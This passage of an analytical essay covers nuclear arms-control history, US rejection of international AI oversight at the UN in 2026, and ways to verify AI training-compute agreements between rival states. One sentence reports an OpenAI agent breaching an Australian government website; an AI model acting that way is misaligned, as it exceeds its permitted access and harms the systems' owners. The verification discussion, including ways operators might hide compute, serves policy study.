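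The other explanation is that the American terms were to blame. Wu criticises American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The commission's vote, ten in favour and two abstaining, gave Moscow an idea of how it would fare in a body where it had no veto. American conduct that summer also did not suggest a government about to disarm. The navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, and in August Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information even with allies.

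Both proposals set an order of steps that put the side moving first at a disadvantage. Baruch's required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories and stop its programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet programme had stopped. Smaller steps, taken in turn, would have left each side less exposed, but they help only if both sides want the final outcome. When negotiators discussed quotas for atomic production in 1948, Soviet instructions still treated quotas as useless without a ban on the weapons themselves.

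The best-supported explanation for the plan's failure is Soviet determination to build a bomb, which would have been enough to defeat it. The cables Holloway describes contain no terms on which Stalin would have stopped. Still, his determination depended partly on what he expected from Washington. Gromyko also recalled that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons. Gromyko was recalling this late and defending his own side, but the American terms put disarmament last, which gave Stalin little reason to expect anything else. A fairer plan would probably have failed too, though the United States never offered one.

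*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that people who study AI governance tend to treat the plan as a warning, although some have revived the idea of international ownership in proposals for a jointly run AI project. The plan is a less clear guide to why states refuse, because the Soviet Union was behind a rival that already had the bomb. Stalin could have refused for security reasons even if he had no objection to common authorities as such.

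### Taking part without being bound: the test-ban treaty

Rivalry explains less of the US Senate's decision to reject the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, and the United States was the first country to sign, in September 1996. The terms suited the United States because it was ahead. It had carried out about half of all the nuclear tests in history, so a ban would have made it harder for others to catch up. Yet on 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass.

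Opponents of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty argued that other countries could cheat with explosions too small to detect. They also feared that the United States might one day have to test again to be sure its ageing warheads worked. Better monitoring could answer the first objection at least in part, but not the second, which concerns a need that might never arise. The treaty did allow a member to withdraw on six months' notice if its supreme interests were at stake. President Clinton promised to consider withdrawing if his advisers could no longer vouch for the warheads, but this did not persuade enough senators. Party politics mattered as well, since Republican leaders went ahead with the vote after Clinton asked them to postpone it.

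The United States nevertheless helped to build and pay for the treaty's monitoring network, which scientists had designed to detect explosions underground, underwater and in the air. The country hosts more than 30 of the network's facilities and has long paid more than a fifth of the budget of the organisation in Vienna that runs it. In 2001 the George W. Bush administration stopped funding preparations for on-site inspections but kept paying for the stations. The first Trump administration wrote in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it would not seek ratification but would continue to support the network.

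A government gives up more control by accepting on-site inspections than by hosting monitoring stations. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a station on American soil records tremors and sends the data to Vienna, and the United States receives data from stations elsewhere, including some in Russia and China. This exchange doesn't let anyone order Washington to do anything. But if the treaty entered into force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council could send inspectors to a suspected test site in the United States over American objections.

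The United States has not ratified the treaty, and its last nuclear explosion was in 1992. In October 2025 Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump can still end the American moratorium on explosions whenever he likes. If the treaty were in force with the United States as a member, he would have to give six months' notice and invoke supreme national interests before he could lawfully order one.

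When the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, it kept foreign inspectors out of Nevada but also helped keep them out of Russia and China. The treaty cannot take effect until all of 44 named countries ratify it, including the United States. China has not ratified it either, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. American officials have accused both of carrying out small secret tests, but no country can demand an inspection under the treaty until it is in force.

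The test-ban case suggests that a government's rejection of a treaty is poor evidence about whether it will share data, pay for equipment or send experts. It may do all three for decades as long as it still decides its own conduct.

### The United States at the UN in 2026

Before the UN General Assembly met in September 2026, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States and China declined to support the call. Trump told the assembly on 22 September that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" the technology. He again argued for staying ahead of China and said he would not "stifle growth".

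Kratsios gave other reasons the next day, when the Security Council met to discuss AI. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that he repeated Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme" and warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". One of his reasons was that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and he said other governments should do the same for their own people.

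Kratsios also questioned whether an international body was competent to govern AI. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted the UN to focus on sharing good practice so that countries could build their own expertise, and he argued that no new authority was needed. In MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator" and described steps Washington had already taken, including testing new models with the companies that make them and setting up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

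He had made much the same case to a friendlier audience in February, at an AI summit in New Delhi, where he said AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control". The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* also reports that he defined AI sovereignty as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people. Under that definition, a country could buy American AI and still be sovereign, which suited an administration trying to sell it.

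The arguments about lawmaking and bureaucracy would apply even if China had no AI industry. The administration's earlier conduct also suggests that competition with China isn't its only motive. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that Trump withdrew or moved to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council in his first term. In 2025 his administration lobbied against the enforcement of the European Union's AI law and told the US government's testing centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Commercial interest is part of the explanation, since European rules can cost American companies money, but it's hard to see how leaving the World Health Organization would protect a lead in AI.

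Some of Kratsios's reasons are weaker than others. National legislatures also struggle to understand AI, and the experts who advise them could advise an international body. His appeal to elected representatives would be more convincing if those representatives were writing the rules. Trump has argued that the United States doesn't need new laws specific to AI, and in 2025 Congress considered blocking most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them, as Kraus recounts. Kratsios's point about accountability is stronger, because American voters can remove a president who regulates AI badly but would have little power over an international regulator.

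The administration has been willing to take part where nobody could bind it. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with allies on certain national security threats, even as the White House opposed frameworks run by international bodies. American and Chinese officials were also discussing the channel for AI incidents in the week of Trump's speech. As with the test-ban network, Washington could exchange information and still make its own decisions.

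China spoke more warmly of cooperation but also made no promise to obey an outside authority. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should work more closely together and improve their regulation and emergency response, all of which a government can support while keeping its veto.

### What refusal costs

In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the argument that binding agreements take away a state's sovereignty. Two years earlier, Germany had refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry arms to Poland through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open. Germany argued that the treaty could not deprive it of its right to remain neutral. The court ruled against Germany and held that the ability to enter into binding agreements is itself part of a state's sovereignty. A government that could never make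 a binding promise would have less power, since nobody would give it anything lasting in return. Germany had signed the treaty under threat of renewed war, so the case is a poor example of free consent, but the principle has survived.

The principle works best for promises with fixed content. A state that agrees to keep a canal open knows roughly what it has given up, but a state that joins a standing authority agrees to rules that other people will write later, which is what Kratsios objected to.

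Much of what speakers asked for that day was closer to a fixed promise. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists Amodei's requests: a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. A treaty could include all of these, along with a right to withdraw, without creating a regulator. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted more. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Miliband hoped for a single set of global standards and that Barrot said countries must regulate AI "just as with the atom back then". The United States responded to these larger requests by rejecting a "scheme of control", but did not discuss most of Amodei's list.

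Refusal also leaves a state exposed to what others build. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that Kratsios never explained how closely guarding sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic caused by a bioweapon designed abroad with AI, or from a cyberthreat that copies itself across networks. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that no member could contain the danger alone. For example, strict regulation of Australian companies would not have stopped the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website. Kratsios's advice to legislate for one's own people does little to protect a country in that position.

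The argument is weaker for the United States than for Australia. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the United States can control more of the danger with its own laws than any other country. It is still exposed to projects in China and to open-weight models. Joining an authority would help with these risks only if the countries running the projects joined too, and a government that has ruled out any limit on itself has little to offer them in exchange.

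In testimony to a US House committee, Beall (2025) called for the United States to dominate AI by building faster and regulating less, but also said that nobody could win a race to superintelligence and that the country might need a treaty with Beijing. Such a treaty would avoid one objection to a UN regulator, because with only two members, neither could be outvoted.

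## What monitoring reveals to a rival state

In a treaty between Washington and Beijing alone, neither could be outvoted, but each would still want evidence that the other was complying. Providing that evidence can mean letting a rival see much more than the treaty covers, including weaknesses it could exploit. This problem is called the transparency–security trade-off. For example, an inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

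Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals could in principle skip an arms race, agree on the settlement it would have led to, and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse to prove their honesty by opening their bases and factories to inspection.

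### A deal without inspections

Their model has two states in a dispute. The arming state may try to build a new weapon. The monitoring state watches for this and can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own, all of which the model treats as costly conflict. Each round has four steps:

1. The monitoring state starts a conflict or offers a settlement of the dispute for that round.
2. The arming state decides whether to admit monitors, and then accepts the offer or rejects it. Rejection also leads to conflict.
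3. If it accepts, it decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm.
4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone knows at once. If it fails, the monitoring state may or may not detect it.

Only one state can arm in this version of the model, but Coe and Vaynman reach similar results in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, where both states can arm.

Without a deal, the arming state keeps monitors out and tries to arm, because the weapon would let it demand a better settlement. Under a deal it refrains, and the monitoring state rewards it with a better settlement anyway. If the monitoring state catches it cheating, the reward ends. A deal that relies only on spies, satellites and intercepted messages is possible if

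δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The letters W, V and k do not mean what they meant in Grieco's formula for relative gains.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---:|
| δ | What a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one round | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance of detecting an attempt that has not succeeded | 0.1 or 0.5 |
| S | What the deal saves the two states together, compared with its collapse | 2 |
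| k | Cost of one attempt to arm | 0.05 |
| W − V | What the arming state gets with the weapon (W), less what it gets if the deal collapses before it has one (V) | 5 |

The left side is the arming state's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain. S is also the largest reward the monitoring state can offer, because if it offered more, it would be better off letting the deal collapse. The arming state loses that reward if its cheating succeeds, since success is public, or if its cheating fails and the monitoring state notices.

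With τ at 0.1, the left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 2 = 0.34. The right side is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.40, so cheating is worthwhile and the deal fails. If τ rises to 0.5, the left side becomes 0.99 and the deal holds. The threshold is about 0.14, so the monitoring state could miss six of every seven attempts and still deter cheating.

A weapon that a state can build faster needs closer monitoring. If λ is 0.2 instead of 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises from 14 per cent to 34 per cent. The threshold also rises with the value of the weapon. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter more when the other side has none.

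### When inspectors learn too much

If spies and satellites cannot detect enough, the arming state can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the state was arming, some imperfect level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon.

Real inspectors learn more than that, and what they learn can make a conflict more attractive to the government that sent them. In the example, suppose the disputed prize is worth 1 in every round, or 10 over time at a δ of 0.9. If the deal collapses with no inspectors in the country, the monitoring state gets 7.5 from the conflict and the arming state gets 0.5. The deal therefore saves 10 − 7.5 − 0.5 = 2, as before. If the arming state had the weapon, it would get 5.5.

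Now suppose inspectors raise the chance of detection to 0.5 but also discover gaps in the arming state's air defences. A conflict becomes worth 9 to the monitoring state and 0.3 to the arming state, so the deal saves only 0.7.

| | Spies and satellites only | Inspectors learn only about compliance | Inspectors also learn about weaknesses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of detection (τ) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
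| What the deal saves (S) | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Expected loss from cheating | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Expected gain from cheating | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Is a deal possible? | No | Yes | No |

The deal fails even though detection is five times better than with spies alone. The monitoring state could get 9 by attacking, so it will not accept less, which leaves too little to reward the arming state for complying. Raising τ to about 0.63 would make the deal work if nothing else changed, but the extra access would probably expose more weaknesses.

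The arming state also has the option of expelling the inspectors and arming openly, while the monitoring state can attack before they leave. A deal with inspections therefore has to satisfy another condition:

1 + δWₒ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Wₒ is what the monitoring state would get from a conflict using what its inspectors had learned, and V is the arming state's 0.5 after the inspectors have left. The 1 is the value of the current round. In the example, the left side is 1 + 8.1 − 0.05 + 0.9 = 9.95 and the right side is 10, so the condition barely holds. If the inspectors learned enough to raise Wₒ above about 9.06, no deal would be possible at any rate of detection.

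According to Coe and Vaynman, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, which they call the transparency requirement, but no more than the arming state can safely expose, which they call the security requirement. When deterring cheating takes more exposure than is safe, no amount of inspection works. The monitoring state would like to promise not to exploit what it sees, but it cannot make that promise believable.

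### Iraq after 1991

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It nevertheless obstructed the most intrusive UN inspections. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors to protect himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost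 all the obstruction occurred at sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

Washington could not rely on spies instead. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and outsiders discovered most of its biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

The evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors is strong. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off, inspections would have reassured the United States and prevented the war. That is less certain, because the United States was already trying to overthrow Saddam and might have continued even if he had proved that he had disarmed. Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, to show that thorough inspection was feasible. But by then Saddam had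 already lost power, which was what he had feared inspections would lead to.

### Arms talks between the world wars

The great powers agreed to limit large warships in the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930, neither of which provided for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one from some source. Small violations of the tonnage limits might escape notice but mattered little.

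The same governments failed to agree on armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army fast, so only inspectors could check limits on either. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and Britain and France thought the system had worked. But Germany had lost the war and could not refuse inspection.

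Britain did not want inspectors at home because they would discover how little war material it had. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". His colleagues worried that France, which relied on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany, might stop believing that promise if it learned of the shortages. The United States feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about American defences in the Philippines.

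Coe and Vaynman found little support in British and American records for another possible explanation, that governments limited battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons. Each country argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive, and the negotiators never agreed on a definition.

### The Cold War

In 1951 the CIA studied what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's forces. Its analysts concluded that more thorough inspection would make it harder for Moscow to hide things but would also disclose more American secrets. They estimated, subject by subject, which side would learn more. They expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily in atomic research, and the United States to gain more from general observation because Soviet society was so closed. The analysts recommended limits on inspection, although they knew that only unrestricted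 access could ensure full Soviet disclosure.

President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 would have let each country photograph the other from the air. Moscow rejected it as a cover for spying. The exchange would have been uneven, because Soviet analysts could already learn a good deal about America from its newspapers, while the United States did not yet have satellites that could photograph Soviet bases. But in 1959 the Soviet government accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where it had no important military secrets.

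The two governments came closer to agreement in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, stresses that both numbers were political judgments of how much doubt a government should accept, not seismological findings. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty, so a compromise on five might not have been enough. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not the underground tests that would have required inspectors.

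A secret paper written for the US arms control agency in 1963 concluded that Moscow mainly feared for its military security, because access to Soviet territory might reveal targets and help the United States destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. The paper's secondary explanation was that Soviet leaders objected to any authority on their soil that they did not control.

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in American production plants either. By the 1972 SALT I agreement, both sides relied on satellites for monitoring. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so SALT I limited launchers. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, but they also acknowledge that a freeze in 1964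 would have left the Soviet Union behind in weapon numbers. Moscow therefore had a reason to refuse even if inspections had revealed nothing.

During the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States demanded the right to inspect any place at any time. As a deal came closer, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States and might learn about stealth technology and radar. Officials began to call the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into even a Kellogg's cereal factory. The 1987 treaty instead allowed continuous monitoring of one production site on each side, with equipment that limited what the inspectors could see.

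The Soviet change of mind is harder to fit into the theory. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, objected that inspectors of conventional forces would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to suspect that the armed forces wanted to hide incompetence from their own government as much as secrets from the Americans. The secrets at Soviet bases were much the same as before, but different people were now judging the risk. A defence ministry can make the trade-off look worse than it is by presenting its own embarrassment as a danger to the nation.

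American demands for inspection were not always sincere. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe to allow on its own territory, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

### How far the cases support the theory

Coe and Vaynman chose settings that differ widely in period, weapons and type of government to see how broadly the theory applies. For Iraq and the years between the wars, they considered almost every deal the parties could have made. The Cold War had too many possible deals for that, so they chose two pairs, each matching a failure with a later success: the 1964 freeze with SALT I, and the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles with the second. They already knew how each negotiation had ended when they chose it, so the pairs illustrate the theory better than they test it.

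Together, the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some very expensive rivalries, but this does not establish that it caused that spending.

The most convincing evidence comes from secret papers, where governments had no need to invent a pretext. In such papers, British ministers in the 1930s and American officials in 1951 and 1987 worried about inspections of their own territory. Soviet records are much scarcer, and Moscow's public complaints prove little because a government that simply wanted to keep arming would also have called the inspectors spies.

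The model also assumes that both states know the odds of winning a conflict and the gains from arming. They can therefore always find a settlement both prefer to a race, provided they can monitor it safely. But if each state expects to win, they may find no such settlement, however good the monitoring is.

### Missiles and biotechnology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties, distinguishability and integration, to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, monitors need closer access. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is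 high, monitors who get close are likely to see other valuable things.

They classified 24 weapons technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites (2 cases). Technology puts few obstacles in the way of agreement. | Warships, aircraft, artillery and others (16 cases). Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none. |
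| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Nuclear and chemical technology and others (6 cases). Agreement is possible with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope. | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and later space technology (5 cases). Agreements almost always fail. |

Long-range missiles became easier to control as they grew distinct from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. American satellites could find the sites but could not show whether they were for missiles or spacecraft, so the United States wanted to inspect both kinds. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads, while the missiles stood in underground silos. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change removed the dual-use problem before SALT I, and that better satellites had little to do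 with it. Their explanation fits with Coe and Vaynman's, because a clear photograph is most useful when the analyst can tell what it shows. One successful negotiation is not enough to show how much the separation and the better satellites each contributed.

Biotechnology has become harder to control. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, as Daley notes, and its building may also hold commercial processes unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no standing inspection system. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to facilities. American negotiators said these measures would not stop a determined cheat and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. If they were right, the protocol offered neither enough transparency nor enough security.

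Fear of disclosure had shaped American policy before that. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, according to which the United States passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia in the 1990s mainly to protect its own work on biological defence, even after learning how large the Soviet programme had been. Daley cautions that ordinary politics also helped to defeat the protocol, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, biological defence and export controls. The first two disputes were about secrets, but the third was about trade, so monitoring that revealed less would not have settled it.

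Nuclear technology can be open to inspection even though its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. But it usually stands apart from other military facilities, so an inspector learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civilian nuclear technology, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear field.

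Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases using their own judgment and a published set of criteria, and only five cases fall into the worst category. They also left out components and supporting technologies such as microprocessors, most of which would have been classified as hard to distinguish and very widely used. No treaty limits these technologies, but governments had little reason to want one, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is.

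### AI computing

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst category. An inspector might need to examine a system's inner workings to learn whether it is military, and the same techniques will spread throughout both armed forces and economies. They suggest that states agree to limit how they use AI instead of what they build. Observers could then watch for harmful uses without entering a laboratory, but they would discover a violation only after the damage was done. AI also resembles the supporting technologies that Vaynman and Volpe left out of their data, so their historical cases are an imperfect guide to it.

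Katzke and Futerman make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, which they expect to be easy to distinguish from most civilian work. Satellites could detect its data centres without revealing anything new to an adversary. The rest of the economy would not be using the project's product until it succeeded, so monitoring would expose few other secrets. A state could reduce the exposure further by keeping the project's training computers away from those that run military AI.

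They also expect states to tolerate more exposure because a race would be so dangerous. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, that danger makes S larger. It may also make W smaller, since a state that builds superintelligence alone could lose control of it. If W is no higher than V, cheating brings no gain and the deal needs no monitoring. But a state that thinks it can control superintelligence will put W much higher, and its rival has to plan for that possibility.

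The claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from commercial AI development is weaker. A satellite can show the size of a data centre and signs of its power supply, but not what the computers inside are doing. An American official said in 1967 that outsiders could often find nuclear plants but usually could not tell what went on inside them without inspection. AI companies already train large general-purpose models to sell, and a superintelligence project might at first differ from theirs only in scale. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or learned to do it with much less computing.

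Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. He points out that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might ask how many chips the cluster has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. A rival could also learn from the answers how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. The answers could also expose a company's most valuable methods.

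Better analysis makes each of these answers more revealing. Even regular reports of total chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model would be ready. It could also keep the data and analyse them again years later with stronger AI. A state deciding what to disclose therefore has to consider analysis tools that do not exist yet. In the model, better analysis raises τ, the chance of catching a cheat, but it also raises Wₒ, what the monitoring state could gain from a conflict.

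Daley thinks that these effects can feed one another:

1. A state fears what its rival might infer and restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use this doubt to demand stricter proof.
4. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the original fear.

He bases the third step on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. The method was real but difficult, and nobody knew exactly how well it would work. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with training runs split among several companies or countries, or with models that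 gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer questions, without further training.

No agreement to monitor AI computing exists between the two countries, so the loop is a prediction based on other weapons. The 1987 missile treaty shows that governments can escape it, because American officials stopped demanding unlimited access once they saw that they would have to grant it too. The same reciprocity could restrain demands for access to data centres, as long as the officials who make them also have to answer for what their own side reveals.

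Governments could also simplify what monitors have to find out. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Nobody would then have had to tell a lorry from a military transport, but the ban would have done enormous damage to their economies. A ban on every training run above a certain size would likewise remove the need to judge a run's purpose, but companies would lose whatever products they hoped to make from it. Daley's proposal would burden companies much less, because they would only have to declare such runs and could carry on with them. Monitors would still have to measure the size of the runs, which would expose some information. Daley also accepts that a state sure of a decisive and lasting lead would not join.

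## Monitoring that discloses less

Monitoring discloses less if both sides agree beforehand on what inspectors need to learn. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors sometimes needed to know only a missile's type. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the instrument that experts developed for this. It distinguished missile types by their neutron emissions, with little disruption at the site.

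Daley proposes a general requirement of this kind for AI, which he calls filterability. Monitors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else they might pick up, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise by the monitors to ignore unrelated secrets would not be enough. Daley accepts that nobody has shown that monitoring of AI computing can meet this standard against a hostile government. Even monitoring that met it would not limit what the rival's spies learn elsewhere.

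### Two nuclear precedents

The Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from both sides of the Cold War, began work in Geneva in 1976, twenty years before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature. Its members worked out how a worldwide network of stations could share recordings of ground movements, and they ran trials. Earthquake recordings contain few military secrets, so governments could take part without revealing much, and they learned what such a network could detect. Negotiators later built the group's ideas into the treaty's verification system.

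The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 disclosed more. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but neither had ratified it, and American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. The two sides measured an explosion together in Nevada in August and another at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the rate at which it shortened showed how large the explosion was.

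Each government let its rival's scientists work close to a live weapon at a secret site. In return, it got a direct measurement that it could compare with readings from distant seismometers. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control, although relations between the countries were also improving for other reasons.

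Both precedents suggest that rivals can test monitoring before they agree on what to limit. Daley warns that an AI version would have to take less than two decades, and that the seismologists worked within an existing arms control system. He suggests short rounds of testing that might begin as separate national exercises or unofficial projects. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists would test what each method detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

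### Checking a training run step by step

Several engineering designs from 2025 and 2026 show how the United States and China could check the declarations in Daley's scheme, which covers training runs above an agreed size.

First, national laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and other operators of large computing clusters to declare their chips and give notice of large runs. A technical secretariat governed jointly by both countries would compare the declarations with other evidence. It would learn roughly how much computing power each country had and when a large run was due. It could miss a data centre that a country did not declare, or a large run split among several companies.

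*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of checking declared computing from that of ruling out undeclared uses and hidden data centres. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, so a cheat who defeated one layer might still be caught by another. Developers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies.

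Next, the operator would keep records that it could not secretly change. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes attaching devices called network taps to a data centre's cables. The taps compute hashes of all the data that passes. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. The operator keeps the data, and the rival receives only the hashes.

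The rival can later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data for a confidential check. The operator cannot substitute harmless data, because the hash wouldn't match. The hashes don't reveal the data, but their number and timing could help the rival estimate how busy the data centre is.

A tap misses anything that leaves by another route. For example, an operator could hide messages in the timing of permitted signals or in the labels that direct data across a network. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway to remove such messages. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. Someone could still carry a disk out of the building, so the plan also requires continuous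 monitoring of who enters and leaves.

A power meter could provide evidence of work that the taps missed, but a given amount of computing can take more or less energy. Suppose a declared job could use 80 to 100 units of energy and the meter shows 100. The job may have used all of it, or it may have used 80 while secret work used the other 20. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines this problem with measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips. A verifier that reads the meter and checks only the numerical precision of the declared work must allow for the worst case, in which some computing is hidden. It can narrow the uncertainty by rerunning the declared job on its own hardware.

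### Proving a claim without showing the data

The operator then has to prove only a limited claim about its records, such as that a run stayed below the agreed size. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a method in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other only the result, and the other can confirm that the correct code ran on the correct data.

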